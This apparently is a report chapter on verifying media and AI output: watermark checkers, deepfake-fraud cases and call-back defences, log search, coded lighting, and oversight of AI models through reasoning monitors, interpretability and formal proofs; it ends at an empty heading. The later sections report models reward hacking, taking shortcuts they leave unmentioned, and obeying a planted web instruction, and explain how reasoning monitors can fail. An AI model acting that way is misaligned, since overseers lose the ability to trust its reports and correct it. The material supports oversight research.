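A mark is useful only to people who can read it. Under the Code, providers should give users, authorities, researchers, civil society and the media a way to check for marks, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Such checks are now largely available for images and audio. Google began letting selected journalists and researchers try its SynthID Detector in 2025 and opened the website to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*).

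| Tool | Who can use it | What it accepts | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Anyone who signs in | Images, video, audio | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |
| OpenAI's public checker | Anyone | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI's signed records and SynthID marks |
| OpenAI's text detector | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Text | OpenAI's text watermark |
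| Claude Content Checker | Anyone | Files, but not pasted text | Signed records |

Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says the SynthID Detector will soon be able to find Apple's marks, as it already can for other companies. The marketing company Switas says Anthropic's file checker dates from 2 September 2026.

The SynthID Detector reports whether it found the watermark in a file, not how likely it is that AI made the file. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, writes that the detector may find no watermark in a synthetic file because the file came from a model that doesn't use SynthID or because heavy editing damaged the mark. Google has published no accuracy figures for the website. In Google's own tests, a related version for partners found 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging changes tested, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.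 That detection rate doesn't cover AI-made images without the watermark.

A clean result, meaning the tool found no mark, is stronger evidence that a picture is real when the tool can recognise more of the synthetic ones. Suppose half of the pictures on a website are synthetic, 70% of those come from companies whose marks the tool can read, and 80% of the marks survive. The tool then finds a mark on 56% of the synthetic pictures, and a picture without a mark still has a 31% chance of being synthetic. Readable marks will be rarer among pictures made to deceive. If only 10% of the synthetic pictures have one, a clean result lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic from 50% to 47%.

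The public has almost no tools for identifying AI-generated text. On 2 December, the day the transition period for older systems ended, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026, in EUobserver) reported that large technology companies were having trouble giving people a way to check whether their tools had generated a text. Aaronson, who had proposed a text watermark four years earlier, said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective tools.

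OpenAI says it restricts its text detector because the detector can miss watermarks and produce false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, a school that checked 5,000 essays that students wrote themselves would get about 50 false matches, and the people reading the results would be teachers rather than the approved researchers OpenAI intends the detector for.

Open access also helps forgers remove marks, from images as well as text. A forger with a checker can edit a marked file, test it, and repeat until the mark disappears. The European Broadcasting Union notes that people have already published tools they say remove SynthID marks (EBU). Google limits daily use of its website and bans automated checking, which should slow this trial and error. Signed records avoid the problem because a forger learns nothing useful from a public key, but plain text can't carry them.

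If only a watermark's maker can read it, newspapers and courts have to take the maker's word for the result, and outside researchers can't measure how often the detector is wrong. OpenAI says it plans to release its watermarking technology as open source, which would let outsiders study the method without the company's key.

### Objections to compulsory marks

Mike Masnick compares the EU's text marks to a badge of shame in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). The concern has some basis, since a suspicious reader may treat any match as proof of cheating or laziness, even if Claude only translated the author's own draft. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that the mark doesn't identify the user, which protects privacy when a text is anonymous but does little for a student whose name is on the essay.

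Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the marks are in the wrong places, because Claude's watermark flags text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a news outlet can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label. The exception for editorial responsibility does allow the outlet to omit the label, but the article may still contain Claude's watermark, since the provider's duty to mark is separate from the publisher's duty to disclose. The objection to flagging edited text applies more to heavy rewriting than to proofreading, which usually leaves too little of the watermark for a checker to find. Translation is harder to classify under the Act, because it keeps the meaning, which points towards the exemption, but replaces every word.

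ArentFox Schiff raises the complaint that a watermark makes a model choose less precise words. The complaint is fair for green lists but weaker for SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted, because SynthID-Text can avoid that distortion.

The most serious objection to marking is that once people get used to seeing labels on AI-generated pictures, they may take the absence of a label as a sign that a picture is real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false news headlines carried a warning, readers were more inclined to believe the false headlines that didn't. If labels on pictures have the same effect, honest companies' labels would make forgeries from models that don't label their output look more trustworthy.

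The Commission defends the rules by arguing that people can make better decisions if they know when AI made something, and that this protects trust in media generally. This is plausible for the large amount of synthetic content that nobody tries to disguise. For the rest, regulators and providers mostly rely on caveats. Google advises users of its detector to gather more than one piece of evidence before they decide, and OpenAI warns that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. But these warnings reach only people who are already suspicious enough to run a check. Someone who scrolls past an unlabeled picture in a feed isn't told that a missing label is little evidence that the picture is real.

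## Checks that do not depend on how the media looks, from 2024

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message looked like phishing, according to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*. But the employee put his suspicions aside after joining a video call with what seemed to be the finance chief and other colleagues. He sent the criminals about $25.6 million in 15 transfers. Prakash (2024) describes the case in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*.

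HKFP (2024) reported that everyone else on the call was fake. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, the criminals had made the video in advance from public footage. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

The employee eventually exposed the fraud by checking with head office, a step that would have worked against any fake. If he had called the real finance chief before the first transfer, on a number from the company directory, the chief could have told him that there was no such transaction. Asking a simple question during the video call, or asking the finance chief to put a hand over his face, would also have exposed this fake, because nobody was there to respond. But a live face swap can answer questions, and some can now stay convincing when a hand covers the face.

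Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). The criminals had not broken into Arup's systems. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took him about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing.

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and then a call that convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up (Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*).

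Even a perfect copy of Vigna's voice would not have given the caller the title. But the executive asked partly because he had noticed a slightly mechanical tone, and the messages had come from an unfamiliar number. With a better clone, he might not have asked. For this protection to last, a company has to require a check based on what the caller is requesting, whether or not anyone is suspicious. *Stop training staff to spot the fake* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the research firm Gartner similarly recommended making verification normal for consequential requests instead of teaching people to spot fakes.

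### Call-backs and second approvers

A call-back relies on a channel the criminal doesn't control. *Deepfake Voice Calls* (Sreedharan, 2026) gives the usual rule, which is to hang up and call the person on a number already in the company's directory, never one the caller supplies.

Because fakes are rare, flags from most detectors are untrustworthy. That rarity does little harm here, because a genuine director will confirm the request. But the calls take time. If a company makes 2,000 large payments a year and each call takes three minutes, they take 100 hours a year.

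Criminals therefore try to stop the call from happening, usually by demanding secrecy. In March 2025, a scammer posing as a chief financial officer contacted the finance director of a multinational in Singapore. A fake lawyer had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. The director then joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive, and the next day he paid more than $499,000. He realised it was a scam only when the scammer asked for another $1.4 million. He alerted his bank, and police in Hong Kong and Singapore recovered the money, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

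The Ferrari impostor also mentioned a non-disclosure agreement, as did an email to an employee of a New York investment bank in October 2024. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes the indictment that followed, which alleges a $129 million fraud. The fake lawyer had a handwritten script for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed. The lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet.

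Someone who has promised secrecy may feel that calling a colleague would break the promise, so a call-back rule needs to cover confidential deals explicitly. An average compliance rate can understate the risk. If staff skip one call-back in 20, more than one fraud in 20 may get through, because criminals try to make their requests seem too urgent or too secret to check.

At the New York bank, the employee authorised a transfer and the back office stopped it. Prosecutors say the group was trying to get about $2.85 million. A second approver helps because the criminal has to fool another person, but the benefit depends on how independent that person is. Suppose a fake would fool each of two approvers 20% of the time. If they check independently, it fools both 4% of the time. If the second mostly trusts the first, and approves 80% of the fakes that the first approved, it fools both 16% of the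 time. In the Arup case, The Standard reported that the criminals had also told other employees to attend the meeting. A second approver who had been on the same call might have added very little protection.

Call-backs can also fail if the criminal has taken over the real person's account or phone number. Replying to a WhatsApp message on WhatsApp is no protection if a thief controls the account. Sreedharan notes that impostors also phone IT helpdesks to get passwords reset. A successful call could give them the account that a colleague later uses for checking. The Arup and Ferrari cases provide little evidence about this danger, since the criminals at Arup had not broken into any systems and the Ferrari impostor used a new number.

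Nobody seems to have published how often call-backs or second approvals fail in practice. The figures from 2025 and 2026 mostly count attacks. In Gartner's survey of 297 senior security leaders, which Heaton reports, 41% had seen at least one incident involving fake audio on a staff call in the past year, and 36% had seen one on a video call. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. Neither source shows how many of the targets had a call-back rule, or whether they followed it. The individual cases are a biased sample too, because a company that catches a fraud with a routine call has little reason to tell a newspaper.

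### Agreed secrets

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, published in December 2024, advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase as a password. It also tells people to look for distorted hands and listen closely to a caller's tone, but those tips will stop working much sooner than the password. Lyu says that a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a convincing voice clone, including pauses and breathing.

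A better clone doesn't help a criminal guess a family's secret word. If the family picks the word at random from a list of 2,000, an impostor has one chance in 2,000 per guess. A pet's name is much easier to guess because it may appear throughout the family's social media posts.

The secret can still leak. Anyone who overhears it can use it later, and a criminal can try to get it by calling the other relative first and asking for it. People may also forget to ask for the secret, especially since these scams often involve a relative who is supposedly in trouble and needs money at once. There is no public data on how often families' or companies' secrets leak.

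A personal question like the one at Ferrari needs no preparation, and the person checking can use a new one each time. But the answer has to be private. If Vigna had recommended the book in a chat message, a criminal who had broken into either man's phone could have looked it up. The real Vigna might also have forgotten the title, and the executive would then have needed another way to check, such as calling Vigna's usual number.

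### Other records of the same event

A checker can compare footage of a public event with records that the person who supplied the footage didn't make. If somebody posts a video of an explosion in a city square, the checker can compare the buildings with satellite images, the shadows with the position of the sun, and the sky with weather reports, and look for footage from other cameras.

Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise-Coded Illumination* why this helps even when the forger has the same information. Each known fact, such as the weather or who was absent, rules out some otherwise plausible videos, so the forger has fewer to choose from.

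But the forger can look up the buildings and the weather before making the fake, and better generators will make those details easier to match. Records that other people made during the event are much stronger evidence, because the forger can't change them and may not know they exist. For example, a bystander's video from the far side of the square might show that nothing exploded.

There is often too little reliable material for these comparisons. A satellite may have passed over hours earlier or photographed only cloud, and a second video may come from the same forger. Even a perfect match with a satellite image shows only that the square exists, which is probably not what is in dispute.

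### Logs of what a model wrote

An AI company can keep a record of its own output. Scott Aaronson considered such an archive at OpenAI. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tests how well one would work.

The company that runs the model stores everything the model writes. When somebody submits a text, the company's software searches this log for the closest match and scores how similar the two are. If the score is above a threshold, the company reports that its model probably wrote the text. The more successful of Krishna and colleagues' two search methods looked for shared words and gave rare words more weight.

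Researchers built a paraphrasing model and used it to disguise 300-token answers written by a version of GPT-2. The table shows how much each detection method caught at a false positive rate of 1%, with 3,000 answers in the log.

| Method | Original answers caught | Heavily paraphrased answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Log search | 100% | 97.8% |
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
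| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% |

Paraphrasing changes the statistics that DetectGPT measures and replaces many of the green tokens, but it keeps most of the content and many of the rarer words.

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that detection must fail as AI writing approaches human writing. Their proof limits what a checker can learn from the text alone, but log search gives the checker extra information. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, the log would still contain a copy of each answer. Krishna and colleagues argue that log search contradicts the proof, but it would be more accurate to say that it avoids the proof's conditions.

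However, detection gets worse as the log grows. A larger log is more likely to contain an answer that happens to resemble something a person wrote, so the threshold for a match has to rise. When the log grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, the share of paraphrases caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for those in the style of Wikipedia. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. If detection kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase, a log of 2 billion texts would catch roughly 95% of the book paraphrases and 63% of the Wikipedia ones. That is a long extrapolation, and better search methods might do much better.

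The storage requirement is modest. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's output would fit in 5 terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard disk.

Like a watermark, log search covers only one company's output and misses models that people run on their own computers. Short texts match too many log entries by accident, so the search caught fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when they were only 20 tokens long. If a model has recited the Gettysburg Address, the log will contain it, and the search will attribute Lincoln's words to the model unless the company also checks its training data. Rewording a text repeatedly lowers accuracy more than paraphrasing it once. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a test in which five rounds of rewording cut the accuracy of log search by 75%, though it's unclear whether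 the texts still meant the same thing.

The privacy problem that Aaronson raised may be the hardest to solve. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, giving only yes-or-no answers, and restricting the number of searches. These limits would protect users' privacy but leave most of the public unable to check anything.

### Coded light

The organisers of a speech or an interview can control the lamps in the room, even though they can't control the phones that record the event. Michael and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, use the lamps to put a hidden code into every video anyone takes there.

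A small controller makes a lamp's brightness rise and fall slightly, between 2 and 9 times a second, in a pattern that looks random. Ordinary cameras can record changes at that rate, and slower changes might trigger their automatic exposure. The changes are weakest at the frequencies where human eyes are most sensitive to flicker.

In a simple case with one lamp and nothing moving, the brightness of a pixel at time t is

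y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t)

Here l is the lamp's normal brightness, c(t) is the code, n(t) is noise, and r is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that spot. Someone who knows the code can estimate r:

r ≈ sum of c(t) × y(t) / sum of c(t)²

Suppose the lamp's brightness is 100, the code over four frames is +1, −1, −1, +1, and r is 0.5. Without noise, the pixel's values are 50.5, 49.5, 49.5 and 50.5. Multiplying each value by the code and adding the results gives 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5, the correct value of r. If a forger pastes in an object with a constant brightness of 50, the sum is 50 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 0, so r appears to be zero.

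Real codes are faint compared with the noise, so most of the experiments used 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second. Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a "code image", which shows the room as if the coded lamp were the only light. Pasted objects usually appear black in it. If several lamps have different codes, each produces its own code image with its own shadows. In one test, the researchers added a stuffed animal to a video of a conference table. Unlike the person in the scene, the toy reflected no coded light and cast no shadow in the code images.

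The code also works as a hidden clock. Software can match each stretch of video to the part of the code that was playing. In an unedited video, the matches form an unbroken diagonal line when plotted against time. A cut makes the line jump, and a change of speed alters its slope. The researchers staged a television interview and edited it so that the guest seemed to support using fake videos in political campaigns. The timing showed that the guest's answers came from a sound check, before the interviewer asked the questions. All the footage was real, so a detector that looks for synthetic faces would have had nothing to find.

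#### Tests and limits

Michael and colleagues tried the method in nine real settings, including a lecture hall and a public event where more than 100 people in the audience didn't notice the flicker. One version used a modified lamp costing less than $50, and another used an ordinary screen. The code survived compression by popular video sites. The timing withstood more extreme compression than the code images did, because software can average over the whole frame to find the timing but needs each small area to build an image.

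Sunlight adds so much noise that the usual matching failed outdoors, so the researchers had to rely on shaded areas. Constant movement blurs the code images. Dark surfaces and spots that the coded lamps don't reach are hard to interpret because they look black anyway.

If a forger multiplies a pixel's brightness by the same factor in every frame, the edit is hard to detect even in good conditions, because the code grows or shrinks with the brightness and the result looks like a surface of a different colour. A forger could recolour a tie this way, and might be able to change the wording on a flat sign.

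Face swaps may become another problem. Good ones now copy the pulse of the person in the original footage, which is also a faint change in brightness, so they might copy some of the lamp's code as well. Michael and colleagues' tests included a deepfake, but one example can't show how well the method would work against better face swaps. If later generators do reproduce the code on a new face, part of the method's advantage will have depended on what earlier generators couldn't do. Its ability to reveal changes in timing should last longer, because a forger who rearranges real footage without knowing the code can't easily make the code's timing consistent again.

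Even a forger who stole the codes would have to make a video that looked right under each lamp separately, which is harder than making one that looks right overall. Michael and colleagues leave open who should keep the codes. If a politician's staff keep them, they could expose a forgery, but they could also refuse to help confirm a genuine clip that embarrasses the politician.

A company called Lightmark now sells a light-based product. Its founder told Televisual that it can create a space where people can trust footage "beyond any doubt". Michael and colleagues are more careful, and say their own method can't guarantee that an analyst will detect manipulation.

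### Anonymous video of distant events

Few of these checks help someone who finds an anonymous video of a distant event. There is nobody to call back, no shared secret to check, and no code in the light from the street lamps. A file signed by the camera would help, but most cameras don't sign their files.

Knowing the source of a video doesn't always show whether it is authentic, either. In February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. A call to the Iranian government could confirm that it released the video, but not that the video was authentic.

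A strike on that scale probably leaves other evidence, such as debris, witnesses and satellite images, but when one person films a beating in a side street, there may be no other evidence that an outsider can reach. An editor who receives that video can check it only with tells and detectors, whose reliability on the newest generators is uncertain, and may have to hold the story until a witness or a second recording turns up.

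## Checks on AI systems themselves, from 2025

An editor with an anonymous video can examine only the file, while a company that oversees its own AI model can examine the text the model writes while it works, the finished work, and the numbers inside the model. Some of this evidence could disappear as models improve, much as signs of AI-generated media did.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the research for *Loss of Oversight*, a report published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They concluded that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to erode. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that today's methods work because models reason in text, have only a limited ability to game tests, and represent information internally in ways people can interpret. None of these properties is guaranteed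 to last, and developers don't routinely track many of them, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

UK AISI itself gave that warning about AI oversight. The comparisons below with tells, detectors and watermarks are this report's interpretation, not the named researchers'.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of trouble. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after obeying an instruction planted on a web page.

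*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. One is that models need it for hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards through the stack. To get a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, needs at least ten passes, with something written down between passes.

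The design ensures only that the written tokens carry the information. People can usually understand the tokens because models learn from human writing and mostly keep using words in the ordinary way.

The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning out of habit, even when they could manage without it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on this habit and how much on models needing to write out their reasoning.

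Training has also tended to leave models' reasoning candid. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the model's results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the final result, training does not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look harmless.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers build and train models today. With much more reinforcement learning, the reasoning could drift away from readable English, because training rewards only the result. Developers could also start scoring the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. Even if they score only the answers, rewarding answers that look good may change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could also let models do long calculations internally, without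 writing out the steps. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant.

Models need to write down their reasoning because of a gap in their capabilities, and that gap already seems to be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model doesn't need to write down its reasoning, harmless-looking written reasoning is weak evidence that it is behaving well, just as a missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text.

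*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that monitoring a model's reasoning can fail. The reasoning may lack the information needed to predict what the model will do, it may contain that information in a form nobody can understand, or the monitor may misjudge reasoning that is clear. A better monitor can fix the third failure and perhaps some cases of the second, but not the first. If the reasoning adds no information to the prompt, no monitor can learn anything from it, much as no detector could work on a generator that had reached the optimum Goodfellow and colleagues described.

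Overseers have one advantage that people checking photographs usually lack. A developer who relies on monitoring wants the model's reasoning to stay readable and can train for that, whereas a forger tries to remove tells. *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that training specifically for monitorability made models easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. Readable reasoning is therefore somewhat like a watermark, which a generator's owner adds on purpose. But it isn't known how well the improvement survives further training, and a developer could still give up readable reasoning for a model that works better without it.

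Developers therefore need to measure how well they can monitor a model's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate how legible the reasoning is and how much of the necessary thinking it covers. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets a harder requirement for basing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on monitoring. The developer must first establish that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

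### Google's training accident

In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during one training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes its tests only because it contains the expected answers.

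*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Anyone who judged the run by the model's words would have thought the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, but no others, would then have missed about four times as many as before.

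In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size and cause of the effect are less certain for larger models. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

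Training a generator to avoid a known tell can have the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 almost stopped using em dashes but had nearly as many other tells as its predecessor. In both cases, the best-known sign became rarer, but what it indicated remained. The loss is more serious in Google's case because the developer wants to find the shortcuts, whereas em dashes are harmless. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it could also recognise them from the solutions.

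### Judging work by inspection

An overseer can ignore the reasoning and judge the finished work, but this requires telling good work from bad. That is especially hard for research proposals, because nobody can quickly test whether an idea will turn out well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, which developers may want to automate.

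Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their judgements and the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred it 60% of the time.

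With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of autonomous work. The test is too small to rank the models.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% afterwards when they were strongly confident. Some had misread a proposal the first time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had written very little reasoning and could not search the web. People and the model might both do better with more effort. Fable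 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

Still, the results suggest that a model that can write a research proposal may not be able to judge one. Inspection works only if the judge can recognise flaws that the author missed or left in. Human researchers seem to judge these proposals somewhat better than models do, but that advantage depends on a gap in capability. Researchers won't automatically become better judges if models' work becomes harder to evaluate.

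Using models as judges might help, because the judges can improve along with the models they judge. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models got much better at recognising AI-written text between 2024 and 2026. But that task has known answers to learn from, while even experts often disagree about research proposals.

Asking more judges is a less promising remedy. As with the readers who voted on AI-written articles, a majority vote corrects individual mistakes only if the judges make different ones, and copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

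### Access to a model's internals

A company that holds a model's weights can record every number the model computes. It can also rerun the same input with some of those numbers changed and see how the output differs. Someone examining a suspicious photograph can rarely do this with the generator that made it. The company keeps this access even as its models become more capable.

The harder part is working out what the numbers mean. One of Anthropic's tools, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each of a model's later numbers would change if one of its earlier numbers changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and applies the result to the layer in question:

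readout = J̄ × h

Here h is the list of numbers at that layer and J̄ is the average table. The readout points to particular words. For example, if someone asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, the lens might show "France" at a middle layer, even if the model writes only "Paris".

The average includes some very noisy positions. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts the activity into groups, calculates a separate table for each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. This version identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

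Each new model needs its own lens, because the lens's tables come from that model's weights. Detectors also need retraining for new generators, but their developers must first obtain examples of each generator's output. A company that trains a model has full access to it from the start.

Overseers therefore have a lasting advantage in their access to a model's internal numbers, but they may not always be able to interpret them. UK AISI warns that future models may represent information in ways people can't understand.

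Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. In its December 2026 update, the team says it now concentrates on research likely to help safety within 18 months, partly because reading models' outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Smith and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

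Outsiders often can't inspect a model's internals. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, a regulator or customer needs the developer's cooperation, just as a newspaper needs the maker's help to check for a watermark that only the maker can read. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can inspect them.

### Machine-checked proofs

With a machine-checked proof, an overseer can verify work by a far more capable author without understanding how the author did it. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called a kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of rules. One of the simplest rules is:

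from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B"

If the starting assumptions are true, and the rules lead only from true statements to true statements, the last line of the proof must be true, no matter who wrote the proof. A more capable AI model can therefore prove more theorems, but it still can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. The model may have tried millions of approaches that failed, but the kernel needs to check only the steps of the one that worked.

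People still have to trust the kernel and the starting assumptions. A kernel is short enough for experts to examine closely, and programmers have written independent checkers for the same proofs, so a mistake in one may be exposed by another. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a proof, which would reveal whether an author had assumed the result.

The method can be used even on very hard problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) noted the announcement of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Mathematicians may want to study such a proof to learn from it, but once Lean's kernel has accepted it, they don't have to follow the argument to know it is valid.

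They do have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If somebody leaves out "positive" when translating this into Lean, the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would correctly accept a disproof of that statement, but the disproof wouldn't apply to Fermat's theorem. They also have to check the definitions, since a statement can look right but use a wrongly defined term.

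The same problem arises with software. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The company must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page says language models are making this kind of software verification feasible at a much larger scale. A person can check the requirements for a sorting program in a minute, but those for a hospital's records system could run to many pages, and people would again depend on inspection to find what was missing. A kernel can't check whether a research proposal is promising or whether a photograph shows what really happened, because nobody knows how to state those claims formally.

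## Planning for detectors that will expire

Organisations will keep using checks that can expire, because they often have no better way to check an anonymous video or a student's essay. They can limit the harm by deciding in advance how they will notice that a check has failed and what they will do next.

| Check | What it rests on | What would end it | How failure would show | What replaces it |
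|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for visible flaws | Errors that current generators make | Better generators | Viewers accept fresh fakes as real | Checking the source |
| Trained detector | Statistical differences between synthetic and authentic media | A new kind of generator, or heavy reposting | It flags fewer fresh fakes | A retrained detector, or none |
| Watermark | A secret key and a mark that survives editing | A leaked key, or easy removal | Marked test files show no mark, or unmarked ones match | A new key, or a search of the company's logs |
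| Signed record | A private key and an honest signing device | A stolen key or a faulty device | The issuer revokes certificates | New certificates, or the original file |
| Call-back | A channel the impostor doesn't control | A hijacked account, or staff who skip the call | Staged frauds succeed | A different channel, or a meeting |
| Reading an AI model's reasoning | Reasoning that the model writes down | Models that reason without writing | Known shortcuts go unmentioned | Checks on results and internals |

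Most of these failures stay hidden unless somebody runs a test with a known answer. For example, a company can have an employee pose as the finance chief and ask for a transfer.

### Testing a detector in use

A detector's published score often measures its performance on generators whose output the developer already had. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises also testing on generators that were absent from training. Both the real and the synthetic test items should resemble what the detector will face in use, including in subject, language and compression.

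Operators can make fresh fakes themselves or download them. The competition behind BitMind's detector publishes its synthetic media in weekly batches, including 50,399 images from ten weeks between May and July 2026, according to Miyachi and Uys. Anyone can choose batches from after a detector's training ended. Those images are probably harder to detect than average, since participants earn more for fooling current detectors. The collection has no authentic media, so operators have to add their own.

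A detector's true and false positive rates need separate tests of different sizes. If the true positive rate is 80%, a test on 200 known fakes will usually measure it to within about 6 percentage points. Confirming a low false positive rate takes more items, because a detector that makes no mistakes on 300 authentic photographs could still have a false positive rate of 1%.

A fall in the true positive rate doesn't always mean that the detector has expired. At its usual threshold, BitMind's detector caught only 41% of pictures altered with LaMa, a program that fills in part of a photograph. But its AUC on them was 0.98, so it nearly always scored them above authentic pictures. Miyachi and Uys think a small synthetic area leaves the score near the threshold. A lower threshold would catch many more of these fakes but produce some extra false positives.

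Quarterly tests are a reasonable start, but operators should also test whenever a major generator comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno's text detectors lost nearly all their power with a single model release.

### Setting a retirement threshold

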